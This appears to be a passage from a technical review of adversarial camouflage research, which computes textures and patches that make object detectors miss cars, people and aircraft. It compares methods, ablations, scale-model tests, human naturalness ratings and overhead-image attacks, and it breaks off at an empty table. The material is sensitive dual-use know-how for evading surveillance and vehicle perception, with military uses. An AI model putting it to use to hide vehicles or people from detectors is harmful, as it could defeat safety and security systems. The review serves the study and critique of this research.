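### What each part of the method contributes

On their project page, Wang and colleagues show images from an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes. The cars in the images have textures computed from different parts of the loss. With the objectness and smoothness terms, the detector misses the car. With the overlap term, it no longer draws a proper box around the car, and with the class term, it gives the car a different label. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each term has its effect.

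Leaving out the smoothness term made the attack slightly more successful, as expected, because the term rules out some textures that would fool the detector. Smoothness should help only when a printer and a camera have to reproduce the pattern, which a digital test cannot measure.

Donghua Wang and colleagues also trained the texture further on images where the attack had failed, but this did little to improve it against other detectors. The extra training may have fitted the texture more closely to YOLOv3's weaknesses. If so, an attacker who doesn't know the opponent's detector would gain more from computing the texture against several detectors at once.

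### The toy-car test

For the physical test, the researchers stuck the printed pattern on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. YOLOv5 detected the plain toy in all 144 photographs and the camouflaged toy in 94, a P@0.5 of 65.28%. The reported drop for Faster R-CNN is much larger, from 128 photographs (88.89%) to 35 (24.31%).

The second result, the drop to 24.31%, may belong to SSD rather than Faster R-CNN, because the paper's text and its results table swap the figures for the two detectors. In the Beihang group's toy-car test, SSD found the plain car in 90% of the photographs and Faster R-CNN in 68%. That makes SSD the better match for a starting value of 88.89%, but this is weak evidence because the two groups used different photographs.

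The paper has another small inconsistency. The directions, angles and other settings it lists for the photographs give 72 combinations, half the stated total of 144. The total is probably right and the list incomplete, because 35 out of 144 is 24.31%, and no whole number out of 72 gives that percentage.

These errors don't change the overall result. The printed pattern worked on a real object, but less well against YOLOv5 than in the digital test. The camouflaged car's P@0.5 was about twice as high in the toy photographs as in the simulator images. With 144 photographs, chance alone could move the YOLOv5 figure by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The total uncertainty is larger because all the photographs show the same toy with the same print.

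A toy also avoids some of the practical difficulties of a full-size car. FCA computes its colors triangle by triangle for one 3D model, so each piece of the print has to go in the right place on a vehicle of exactly that shape. In their 2022 survey, Donghua Wang and co-authors themselves describe such full-coverage textures as hard to put into practice. A test of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle came only later, in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* by Di, Cai and colleagues (2026).

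## How do newer methods make the simulated vehicle match a real one?

Software computes a camouflage pattern using rendered images of a car. If the rendering has the wrong light, shadows or paint, the pattern will depend on features that no real car has. FCA lost most of its effect when Unreal Engine rendered the car instead of FCA's own renderer, and Suryanto found smaller losses for three other methods in the same test. YOLOv3 detected the car better in all three cases, with its average precision rising from 89% to 96% for the Beihang group's DAS, from 17% to 42% for a Korean method called DTA, and from 1% to 7% for DTA's successor, ACTIVE.

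### Learned light and weather

DTA (2022) and ACTIVE (2023) come from a group at Pusan National University that includes researchers from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development. Both use a neural network that imitates the simulator's graphics engine. Given a pattern and an image of a plain car in a scene, the network predicts how the engine would draw the car with that pattern on it, including shadows and reflections. Unlike the engine, the network can pass gradients back to the pattern.

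DTA repeats a small square pattern across the car using a simple projection that distorts it on curved panels. ACTIVE projects the pattern from three directions and blends the results, so one pattern fits any car. In an ablation on YOLOv3, average precision was 60% without this projection and 44% with it. Random changes to brightness, contrast and size during optimization lowered average precision to 39% on their own and to 22% with the projection.

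Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, extended their method RAUCA, from Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen. They argue that a projected pattern never lands on the car in quite the same way in the optimization and in the test. RAUCA instead optimizes a UV map, a flat image that software wraps around one particular 3D model, like a label around a bottle. It uses the same basic renderer as FCA and adds a network that corrects the light:

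$$I_{\text{car}} = E_1\odot R(M,T;\theta)+E_2$$

*R* is the car as the basic renderer draws it. The network computes two maps, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, from an image of a white car in the same place and weather. The first map multiplies the brightness of each pixel and the second adds to it. If two neighboring points of a pattern have a brightness of 0.8 and 0.2, shadow halves both, and fog adds 0.3, they appear as 0.7 and 0.4, with half the original contrast between them. Without these maps, an optimizer may produce a pattern that depends on faint contrasts that disappear in such weather.

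Zhou and colleagues computed the RAUCA pattern from simulator images in 16 kinds of weather, combining four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. They tested it on six detectors, including YOLOv3, which they had also used to compute it. Average precision over all six was 75% for a plain car, 45% with FCA, 31% with DTA, 22% with ACTIVE and 8% with RAUCA. In weather they had not used in the optimization, average precision was still 8% with RAUCA, compared with 23% with ACTIVE.

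They also compared renderers while keeping nearly everything else the same. Average precision was 20% with FCA's renderer, 9% with the lighting network added, and 8% after a further change that updates every point of the UV map. The original renderer never updates many of these points, so they stay random noise.

Even with FCA's old renderer, though, the new procedure did far better than FCA's own pattern, at 20% against 45%. Most of RAUCA's advantage over FCA therefore has other causes, and the training images are probably one of them. With images in the simulator's default weather only, average precision was 23%. It was 17% with the first set of 16 weather conditions and 8% with an improved set, which also varied the camera positions more and gave the car the surface of a sticker instead of glossy paint. (The 17% fits the individual results only if the 90% printed for YOLOX is a misprint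 for 30%.)

When Zhou and colleagues removed the smoothness term from RAUCA, the detector's average precision rose from 8% to 16%, so the term had strengthened the attack even though nothing had to be printed. This contradicts the ablation of FCA, in which the term slightly weakened the attack. The term may keep the pattern from fitting fine details of the training images that do not recur in other views.

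Each new vehicle needs its own UV map and some retraining of the lighting network. Zhou and colleagues did this for two more cars, a boat and an airplane. In the simulator, average precision on the airplane fell from 95% to 16%.

### Scenes built from photographs

RAUCA still depends on a ready-made 3D model and a simulated street. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents PGA, which instead reconstructs the vehicle and its surroundings from photographs. The method comes from Sun Yat-sen University and several partners.

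3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a color, and its strength at a point **x** is

$$g(\mathbf{x})=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)\Big)$$

where **μ** is the center of the blob and Σ describes its size, stretch and direction. The strength is 1 at the center and fades smoothly outward. The software starts with a rough cloud of points derived from the photographs, then adjusts the blobs until its drawings match the photographs. To draw a new view, it projects the blobs onto the image and blends them according to their opacity. Gradients can pass through all of this, so an attacker can go on to adjust the car's colors until a detector fails.

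In principle, someone with photographs of a vehicle but no 3D model of it could use this approach. Lou and colleagues also extended it to infrared images and to objects other than vehicles.

PGA uses ordinary Gaussian splatting, in which a blob's color can change with the viewing direction. This helps reproduce highlights, but it also lets the optimizer give a car door different patterns for cameras in front and at the side, even though a printed door can have only one.

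*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by storing the surface's color, roughness and metallic shine separately from the light that falls on it. The method can then relight the car during optimization, and a second model changes the background to match.

They also question the usual objective of optimizing the average over all views. A pattern that hides a car from 95 directions and fails from 5 has a good average, but a camera may be in one of the 5. R-PGA searches for combinations of angle, distance and light in which the pattern does worst, and improves it there. Lou and colleagues report that it lowered average precision by a further 6.56% in digital tests and 6.12% in physical tests, compared with the best competing method. These are probably percentage points.

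Image generators offer an easier way to vary the scene. *PhyCamo*, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, describes a method from Zhejiang University of Technology. It imitates a more distant camera by shrinking a training image and having a diffusion model, a type of image generator, fill in the area around it. The method also has an unusual objective, which is to change the pattern until the detector's internal representation of the image resembles that of the same street without a car.

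Zhang and colleagues report better results than six earlier methods, but the comparison does little to test realistic rendering. They ran ACTIVE with FCA's renderer instead of its own, to compare only the objectives. They also tested PhyCamo on 900 images of a tank model, which is rare in this literature.

### Getting more out of each simulated view

Realistic images help little if the optimizer handles them badly. Liang and colleagues had found that FCA's procedure produced scattered updates from distant views and conflicting updates from different angles, and they designed a correction for each.

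The first correction is for distance. Suppose a strip of the car door has nine texture points. An image taken from nearby contains all nine, so each one gets a gradient. An image taken from far away may contain only points 2, 5 and 8. Optimizing on the distant image then changes only those three points, which produces speckle instead of a shape that a distant camera could resolve. Liang and colleagues copy each gradient to the nearest points that have none, up to a maximum distance, so points 1 and 3 change with point 2, points 4 and 6 with point 5, and points 7 and 9 with point 8.

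The second correction handles conflicts between viewing angles. Suppose two views share two texture points, and each view's gradient gives how much to brighten or darken each point. The gradient is (3, 0) for the first view, from which the detector still finds the car easily, and (−2, 2) for the second. Their average is (0.5, 1), so the first point hardly changes, although hiding the car from the first view depends on changing it.

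Liang and colleagues rank the views by difficulty and keep the hardest one's gradient as it is. From each of the others, they subtract whatever lies along the gradients already processed:

$$g_2^{\perp}=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1=(-2,2)+\tfrac{6}{9}(3,0)=(0,2)$$

The average is now (1.5, 1). The same step prevents two nearly identical views from counting twice. The conflict remains, but the method favors the harder view, so the easier view may become harder.

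An ablation in the simulator shows what each correction adds:

| Average precision on the camouflaged car | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 11.75% | 40.95% |
| Conflicts between angles only | 8.63% | 31.63% |
| Distance only | 3.45% | 18.33% |
| Both | 2.16% | 14.57% |

The distance correction accounts for most of the improvement. It also improves the attack on Faster R-CNN, which Liang and colleagues did not use to compute the pattern. Together the two corrections make each optimization step about 23% slower.

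In the same test, average precision with RAUCA was 13% on YOLOv3 and 23% on Faster R-CNN. The new method also did better in all five kinds of weather, for example with 5% against 30% at noon and 2% against 27% at night. This is surprising because Liang and colleagues describe no lighting network and paste a rendered car into simulator backgrounds, much as FCA does. In a simulator, at least, better optimization can apparently make up for simpler lighting.

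Their abstract describes the gains over RAUCA as increases in attack success rate of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles, but these figures are percentage-point differences in average precision.

*Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses the conflicts by changing the weight of each gradient.

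### Making the pattern fit a car that already exists

Researchers have typically put triangle-by-triangle textures like FCA's on a physical car by printing pictures of the rendered car from a few sides and cutting out the panels. This distorts the pattern wherever a panel curves away from the camera.

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts with the flat print instead. Its method, PAV-Camou, comes from a team at Beijing Forestry University, Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University. Before the optimization, the team flattens the car's surface into a UV map and adjusts the map to minimize stretching and compression. Small errors remain because a curved panel cannot be flattened without distortion, just as a flat map of the Earth is always distorted.

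PAV-Camou covers only part of the car, and Liu and colleagues use two renderers for each image. A differentiable renderer draws the patterned areas, because optimizing the pattern requires gradients. CARLA's more realistic graphics supply everything else, including the windows, the wheels and the street. The pattern is therefore optimized on images that realistically show the uncovered features a detector could still use to recognize the car.

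They tested both ideas on a 1:20 model of a Chevrolet Impala on a turntable and measured the share of video frames in which a detector found the car. Faster R-CNN, which they had used to compute the pattern, found the plain model in 82% of frames and the patterned one in 9%. It found the patterned car in 50% of frames when they used the differentiable renderer alone, and in 46% when they left out the adjusted map. These results are rare physical evidence that rendering and fit matter.

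Oddly, YOLOv3 found the car more often with a pattern made without either improvement (almost 80% of frames) than with no pattern (63%). With the finished pattern, it found the car in 1% of frames. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/88, so each probably comes from just 88 frames of one model car.

The finished pattern did poorly against SSD, which still found the car in 71% of frames. FCA did better than PAV-Camou against one of the six detectors, the transformer model DINO, which found the car in 6% of frames with FCA and 13% with PAV-Camou.

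FPA, the method in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, also produces a flat map, which can be cut up and applied as stickers. The researchers, at Northwestern Polytechnical University, vary the type and strength of the light and the reflectivity of the stickers inside the 3D renderer. The renderer applies the light to the car's 3D shape before producing a flat image, so they do not need to train a lighting network. A diffusion model generates the pattern. A pattern computed with only 20 background images was nearly as effective as one computed with the full set of simulator images from Beihang.

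FPA's lead over RAUCA depends on which detector the researchers used to compute the camouflage. Averaged over YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, average precision was 91% for a plain car, 27% with RAUCA and 19% with FPA computed on YOLOv5. However, Zhou and colleagues computed RAUCA on YOLOv3. FPA computed on that same detector lowered average precision only to 35%, so RAUCA did better in the fairer comparison.

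The FPA researchers also report an attack success rate of 96% to 98% at all five light levels they tested. They defined this rate as the share of all test images in which no box reached a confidence of 0.5. But they rendered the test images with the same software they used for the optimization, so the result does not show that the simulated light is realistic.

### What remains on a scale model

All these groups also tested printed patterns on physical objects. The table shows how five of the methods performed in simulation and on a scale model, each against a detector that the researchers used to compute the pattern. The rows are not comparable because the cars, views and measures differ.

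| Method | Detector and measure | Simulation, plain → patterned | Scale model, plain → patterned | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | YOLOv3, average precision | 91% → 20% | 91% → 9% | 1:10 |
| RAUCA | YOLOv3, average precision | 65% → 1% | 86% → 30% | 1:12 |
| FPA | YOLOv5, average precision | 98% → 9% | 99.5% → 44% | 1:24 |
| PAV-Camou | Faster R-CNN, precision for "car" in simulation (P@0.5), share of frames on the model | 87% → 9% | 82% → 9% | 1:20 |
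| PhyCamo | YOLOv3, attack success rate | 97% success | 75% success | 1:64 |

RAUCA, FPA and PhyCamo were clearly less effective on a physical object than in simulation. ACTIVE was more effective, possibly because the test conditions were easier. When Zhou and colleagues printed ACTIVE's published pattern for their own 1:12 car and photographed it in sunlight, shadow and dim light, YOLOv3's average precision was 43%, not 9%. Liang and colleagues used a 1:24 car and also found real conditions harder than the simulator, especially when the camera was low.

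The differences between methods also shrink on physical cars. Over six detectors, RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE was 14 percentage points in the simulator and 5 on the 1:12 scale cars. Average precision on the scale cars was 92% with no camouflage, 74% with FCA, 67% with DTA, 50% with ACTIVE and 45% with RAUCA. Zhou and colleagues' improved version of RAUCA beat the first version by about 3 points on the physical cars, but did slightly worse on two of the six detectors. Zhou and colleagues measured the separate contributions of the renderer and the weather images only in simulation, as Liang and colleagues did with their two gradient corrections.

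The best evidence that the newer methods help outside the simulator comes from the FPA researchers' independent comparison of RAUCA and FCA. They printed the RAUCA, FCA, ACTIVE and DTA patterns for a 1:24 Audi and took 100 photographs of each. YOLOv5's average precision was 86% with FCA, 88% with DTA, 68% with ACTIVE and 59% with RAUCA. Faster R-CNN's was 87% with FCA, 89% with ACTIVE and 76% with RAUCA, again the lowest of the four. RAUCA therefore outperformed FCA on both detectors, while ACTIVE did so only on YOLOv5.

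In these studies, no one tested any of the five methods in the table, or Liang and colleagues' gradient method, on a full-size vehicle, although Liu and colleagues designed PAV-Camou specifically for real cars.

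## Can a pattern fool a detector and still look ordinary to people?

A garish texture can give a vehicle away to people, so many researchers have tried to compute patterns that people would mistake for ordinary paint, a decoration or part of the landscape. They have often claimed success without testing it. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. In 20 of them, researchers called their attack natural or hard for people to notice. Eleven of those 20 papers include no experiment to support the claim, and only five include a test on people.

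### Breaking up a model's attention map

Beihang's Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), the 2021 pattern that covers part of a car, was an early attempt to fool a detector without drawing people's notice. "Dual" refers to the model's attention and a human observer's.

A model's attention map is a heat map of the parts of an image that raise its score for a particular class. An image network contains many filters, and each filter *k* produces a grid of numbers, *A*<sup>k</sup>, that are high wherever the filter responds. The software calculates how much the score for "car" would rise if each filter responded more strongly, and uses the result as a weight *w*<sub>k</sub>. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

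$$S_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a picture of a car, the hot part of the map usually lies on the car. Jiakai Wang and colleagues change the car's texture until this hot area breaks up and cools down. They treat adjoining pixels above a threshold as one region and minimize

$$L_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{G_r}{N-N_r}$$

where *K* is the number of hot regions, *G*<sub>r</sub> the sum of the attention values in region *r*, *N*<sub>r</sub> the number of pixels in it, and *N* the number of pixels in the whole map. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has a single hot region of 30 pixels, each with a value of 0.8. The loss is 24/70, or 0.34. If the region splits into three regions of 10 pixels with the same values, the loss drops to 8/90, or 0.09. Cooling those pixels to 0.4 halves it again. The formula doesn't contain the car's position, so it works against the car only because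 the heat is there to begin with.

Attacking the map instead of one detector's output is meant to help the pattern transfer to other models. If different models rely on the same parts of a car, a pattern that breaks up one model's map should break up the others' too. Wang and colleagues offer only thin evidence that models share this reliance, an analogy with human brains and a comparison of four classifiers' maps of a panda. They did test transfer fairly, though, by computing the pattern on one model and measuring its effect only on others.

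The part of the method that deals with human attention contains no model of human attention. It starts with a seed image, a smiley, painted on the car, and penalizes departures from it:

$$L_e=\big\lVert(\beta E+1)\odot(T_{\text{adv}}-T_0)\big\rVert^2$$

*T*<sub>0</sub> is the texture with the original smiley, *T*<sub>adv</sub> is the altered texture, and *E* is 1 on the outlines of the smiley and 0 elsewhere. With *β* set to 8, a change on an outline has nine times the weight of the same change elsewhere, and the formula squares the result, so the penalty is 81 times as large. The optimizer therefore mostly recolors the areas between the lines, and the smiley stays recognizable. Wang and colleagues reason that people identify things by their shape and are less bothered by a painted picture on a car than by meaningless blotches.

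The table gives P@0.5, which the group describes only as a measure that reflects both box overlap and precision.

| Detector | Simulator, plain → DAS | Toy car, plain → DAS |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92% → 73% | 100% → 92% |
| SSD | 82% → 66% | 90% → 56% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86% → 62% | 68% → 44% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89% → 70% | 94% → 55% |

These were good results for 2021. DAS beat three earlier methods in all of these tests except YOLOv5 in the simulator, where it came a close second. But when Lyu and colleagues later retested DAS in a simulator, it lowered average precision less than a random pattern did. The average over six detectors was 78% for a plain car, 72% with DAS and 68% with the random pattern.

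DAS probably did poorly in retests mainly because it covers only part of the vehicle. When Xie and colleagues applied it to all visible surfaces, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 48% to 12%, the lowest for any pattern in their comparison, including their own. So the attention idea is stronger than the retests of the original pattern suggest. But the fully covered vehicle no longer looked natural, and volunteers rated it 2.6 out of 10.

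### The 2024 extension

Triplet Attention Suppression added a third term to the method. Besides scattering the attention map for "car", Wang and colleagues now strengthen the map for a wrong class on the car's surface. In practice, the wrong class is whichever one a classifier assigns to the seed image. They call the effect lateral inhibition, after the way neighboring nerve cells suppress each other.

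They tested the new version only on classifiers. In the simulator, it lowered the accuracy of six of them by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 23 for DAS. In a survey of 165 people, the new pattern scored about 4 out of 10 for naturalness, lower than the old one.

In the extension, the average attack success rate was 48% on the six classifiers, which are all convolutional networks, like the one used to compute the pattern. It was 30% on vision transformers and 17% on large models that process both images and text. Models with different designs apparently rely on different parts of the picture, so the attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know which model the opponent uses.

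### Noticed but not suspected

Xie and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that a pattern can be conspicuous without arousing suspicion. Their example is *itasha*, cars covered in anime graphics. People stare at such a car but take the graphics for art.

Their own method, UYE, nevertheless starts with background matching, computing a base texture that differs as little as possible from images of the surroundings. It then alters this texture to move attention off the vehicle, using attention maps from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. Unlike DAS, it uses the vehicle's outline, so it can lower attention inside the outline and raise it outside. One further term keeps the pattern close to the base texture, and another rewards a high naturalness score.

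That score comes from a small network trained to imitate the ratings that GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, gave to 5,000 images. Xie and colleagues first compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of 20 volunteers, and with carefully designed prompts the correlation was 0.93. But this correlation is based on only seven pairs of averages, one for each pattern, and GPT-4o rated the worst of them much too high. It gave *CAMOU* 3.6 points where people gave 1.6. It also rated the finished UYE pattern at 5.9 and the unpainted vehicle at 5.2, but a high rating for UYE is expected because the pattern was optimized using the network that imitates GPT-4o.

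UYE was a strong attack in the simulator, where it cut average precision from 56% to 22% on YOLOv8 and from 60% to 28% on Co-DETR, a transformer detector. It mostly failed on a toy truck photographed on asphalt. YOLOv8's detection score rose from 0.74 for the plain truck to 0.84 for the patterned one, and the score from a second detector, GroundingDINO, fell only from 0.92 to 0.80. Xie and colleagues still rank UYE first in this test because half of their overall grade is based on GPT-4o's rating of its appearance.

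CNCA, from Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, uses an image generator to design the camouflage. The user types a description such as "yellow black graffiti" or "snake texture", and a diffusion model draws the car's flat texture map. Lyu and colleagues add a second input alongside the text and optimize it to make YOLOv3 fail, while the generator's training keeps the result looking like a picture. With six different descriptions, YOLOv3's average precision ranged from 48% to 56%, compared with 71% for a plain car. Over six detectors, CNCA was about as effective as ACTIVE, the Korean pattern (50% for both).

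The camouflage also worked on a 1:12 model car, where average precision fell from 71% to 36% on YOLOv3 and from 92% to 69% on RetinaNet. Lyu and colleagues say they use text input partly so that the camouflage can suit forests and deserts, but none of their six descriptions is of a landscape.

### What people said about the patterns

| Study | Raters | Scale | Unpainted car | Patterned cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
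| Wang and colleagues (DAS) | 106 | 1 to 10, reported as a percentage | Not rated | DAS 60%, three others 40% to 43% |
| Li and colleagues | 126 | 1 to 5 | 3.93 | Best of five attacks 2.77 |
| Lyu and colleagues (CNCA) | 45 | 1 to 5 | 4.68 | CNCA 2.84, four others 1.84 to 2.11 |
| Xie and colleagues (UYE) | 20 | Up to 10 | Not rated | UYE 6.0, four other attacks 2.4 to 4.8 |

In the two studies that included an unpainted car, people easily told it apart from the camouflaged ones, and even the best pattern scored more than a point lower on a five-point scale. A study without an unpainted car can only show that one odd-looking pattern is less odd than another. The DAS figure is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it converted scores from 1 to 10 into a percentage of people who found the pattern natural.

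Li and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies, and three of the researchers had also worked on DAS. They showed each student 320 simulator images for 2.5 seconds apiece and recorded their eye movements before asking for a naturalness rating. Images scored lower when people's gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. This fits the theory behind DAS, but people looked at DAS cars no differently than at cars with other adversarial patterns. Replacing the smiley in DAS with a picture of a cat raised its naturalness score by 5%.

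Test conditions can also change which pattern looks more natural. A pattern called UPC looked more natural than another, AdvCam, over the whole set of images, but less natural at 10 meters. Distance, light and camera angle together could raise a pattern's score by as much as 35%. The choice of pictures shown to raters can therefore change the ranking. Software does not solve this problem yet. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings, and its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.75 on simulator images but only 0.43 on real photographs.

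### The price in attack strength

The smiley term in DAS, which was meant to make the pattern look ordinary, weakened the attack only slightly but also changed the appearance little. Four classifiers averaged 65% accuracy on the plain car, 36% when Wang and colleagues used only the attention term, and 39% when they added the smiley term. The smiley term raised the result's similarity to a harmless image from 0.69 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical.

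UYE's attack weakened more when its pattern was made to look natural. Without the two appearance terms, average precision was 12% on both YOLOv8 and Co-DETR. With them, it was 22% on YOLOv8 and 28% on Co-DETR, while the naturalness score given by GPT-4o rose from 3.8 to 5.9.

Lyu and colleagues most directly measured the trade-off between fooling a detector and looking ordinary. They limited the size of the adversarial input to their image generator, then asked people to rank the five resulting textures.

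| Limit on the adversarial input | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3's average precision | 61% | 45% | 48% | 48% | 52% |
| Average naturalness rank (5 is best) | 4.79 | 3.54 | 3.33 | 1.46 | 1.71 |

The five average scores add up to about 15, as ranks from 1 to 5 should, so the first texture's 4.79 means that nearly everyone ranked it first, not that it looked like normal paint. It was also the weakest attack. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 made the attack much stronger and the pattern moderately worse-looking, but raising it further made the pattern both uglier and less effective. Lyu and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable, but in their table it holds only between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the optimizer was perhaps using inputs that the generator had never learned to handle.

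### From a city street to a field

Nearly all of these ratings concern a car on a simulated street, where "natural" means roughly that someone might have painted a car this way. Li and colleagues used two backgrounds and found that the background had no significant effect on the ratings, so people apparently judged the paint job rather than how well the car blended in. A smiley or graffiti has an innocent explanation on a city car but not on a truck at the edge of a forest, and the ratings don't test concealment in the field, which is the usual military requirement.

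Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) made this objection to DAS in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*. They work at the Academy of Military Science, and Donghua Wang, who also worked on *FCA*, is a co-author. Their main target is a simulated person rather than a vehicle, placed in a snowy valley, a forest and a desert, which they describe as common scenes in military applications.

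Their method also has two stages. The first computes a texture that differs as little as possible from ten images of the scene. The second recolors some or all of the model's 1,840 surface triangles to fool YOLOv3, with a penalty for differing from the first texture. If only some triangles may change, the method selects them by differential evolution, which repeatedly mixes and alters a set of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. In one scene, the attack succeeded in 67% of images with 800 triangles selected this way and in 59% with 800 selected at random.

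The percentage in the table is the share of test images in which YOLOv3 correctly detected the person at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The second number is the mean squared difference in color between the person and the scene, so a lower number means a better match.

| Scene | No camouflage | Background matching only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy valley | 100%, 858 | 73%, 252 | 25%, 327 |
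| Forest | 100%, 729 | 69%, 169 | 24%, 299 |
| Desert | 100%, 1,377 | 30%, 118 | 10%, 525 |

Sun and colleagues' measurements contradict their claim that the second stage does not impair naturalness, above all in the desert, where the mismatch with the background more than quadrupled. The second stage also helped least there, because plain background matching had already hidden the person in 70% of the images. The full pattern transferred unevenly, with Faster R-CNN still finding the person in 51% to 77% of images, depending on the scene.

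Sun and colleagues did not have people rate these images, and they ran no physical tests. Color difference is a crude stand-in for human vision. A texture that has to match many backgrounds drifts toward their average color, and an observer may still notice an outline, a shadow or movement. But when Xie and colleagues applied the method to a vehicle in city scenes, their volunteers gave it 6.1 out of 10, slightly more than UYE.

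American researchers have faced the same conflict between matching one place and matching many. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the work, use a diffusion model to repaint vehicles in real photographs. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, so the vehicle would need repainting whenever it moved. The other copies something typical of the whole scene, such as grass. This second version is more practical and was almost as effective. On ground-level photographs, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 86% to 15% with the first and 17% with the second. But each edit only has to work in one photograph, from one angle, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does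 not model the vehicle's 3D shape or changes of viewpoint.

Their human test was also narrow. Participants picked the method whose result best matched a reference area, and chose the new method in 53% of cases for the first version and 85% for the second. They didn't have to find a vehicle, and neither did people in the rating studies, who judged a car they had already been shown. Xie and colleagues mention that older camouflage research timed how long volunteers took to spot an object, and that would be a far better test for a vehicle in a field.

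The nearest substitute in these studies is DeepGaze, a model that predicts where people will look. Xie and colleagues used it to estimate how strongly each vehicle draws the eye. The plain vehicle scored 0.24, the background-matched one 0.27, UYE 0.36 and DAS 0.40. By this estimate, every pattern they tested drew more attention than the plain vehicle.

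## How are aircraft and vehicles hidden from overhead cameras?

From above, a parked aircraft is a small, nearly flat shape that may point in any direction. Researchers trying to hide one from a detector usually don't need a 3D model, because a flat patch pasted into an overhead photograph looks much as it would in reality. Most of these methods therefore use patches again, placed on the aircraft or on the ground next to it. But a patch covers far fewer pixels in an overhead image than in a street scene.

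### What changes with the camera overhead

If each pixel of a satellite image covers a square of ground 0.5 meters wide, an aircraft 35 meters long spans 70 pixels, and a patch 3 meters wide spans 6, or 36 pixels in total. Each pixel records roughly the average color of its square. If the patch is a checkerboard of black and white squares 25 centimeters wide, every pixel averages equal amounts of black and white, and the image shows plain gray. The image therefore loses the fine texture that close-up attacks rely heavily on. A square has to be at least a meter wide for at least one pixel to be certain to fall entirely inside it.

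A car is smaller still, covering about 9 by 4 pixels at the same resolution, and a 1.2-meter-long sheet on its roof is two or three pixels long. A drone at 60 meters records much finer detail, so a pattern that works against a drone may be invisible in a satellite image.

The pattern also has to work at every rotation, because aircraft on an airfield can face any direction in an overhead image, whereas cars appear upright in street-camera images. Haze reduces the contrast within the pattern, and the pattern's brightness changes with the sun over the day.

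A camera directly overhead helps the attacker because a patch on a roof or wing keeps its shape in the image, and the tires that made FCA fail at eye level are out of sight. A drone camera pointed at an angle reduces this advantage.

### Patches over aircraft and around real cars

The idea of a patch for aircraft came from the Netherlands. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) addressed the difficulty of quickly covering large objects, such as aircraft, with camouflage nets. Most of the researchers were from the research organization TNO, and two were from the Dutch defense ministry. The team expected software to do the first sorting of drone footage, so the patch only had to fool the software.

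The method adapts one that Thys and colleagues had used to hide people. A program pasted the patch onto every aircraft in 2,200 overhead images and adjusted the patch to lower the highest objectness score that YOLOv2 gave in each image. The images came from DOTA, a collection of labeled pictures from Google Earth and satellites. The program turned the patch to a random angle each time, so the finished patterns were mostly circular, since a circular pattern looks the same from every direction.

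Adhikari and colleagues tested the patches on 850 other images and compared them with patches of random noise in the same place. The table gives average precision, which is 100% without a patch because the detector's own detections served as the correct answers.

| Patch width, as a share of the aircraft's box | Random noise | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, on the aircraft | 52% | 6% |
| 10%, on the aircraft | 94% | 38% |
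| 20%, beside the aircraft | 99% | 83% |

On an aircraft whose box is 35 meters wide, these patches would be 7 and 3.5 meters wide. When one false alarm is accepted in every five detections, the larger patch hid every aircraft it was placed on. But about half of its effect came from covering part of the aircraft, as the noise patch shows. The smaller patch is better evidence that the pattern itself matters. A less colorful version of the smaller patch was much less effective, and splitting the patch in two did not help.

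Adhikari and colleagues had not tried a printed patch on an actual airplane. They expected it to work about as well, because printed patches had worked for hiding people.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues at the University of Adelaide and the University of South Australia printed adversarial patterns for cars. They made two designs. One was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters for the roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 meters long and 20 centimeters wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car, so a driver can park inside them without changing the car.

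The researchers filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters. The detector was a YOLOv3 retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They measured the attack's strength by dividing a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Car | Side street, roof patch | Side street, strips | Car park, roof patch |
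|---|---|---|---|
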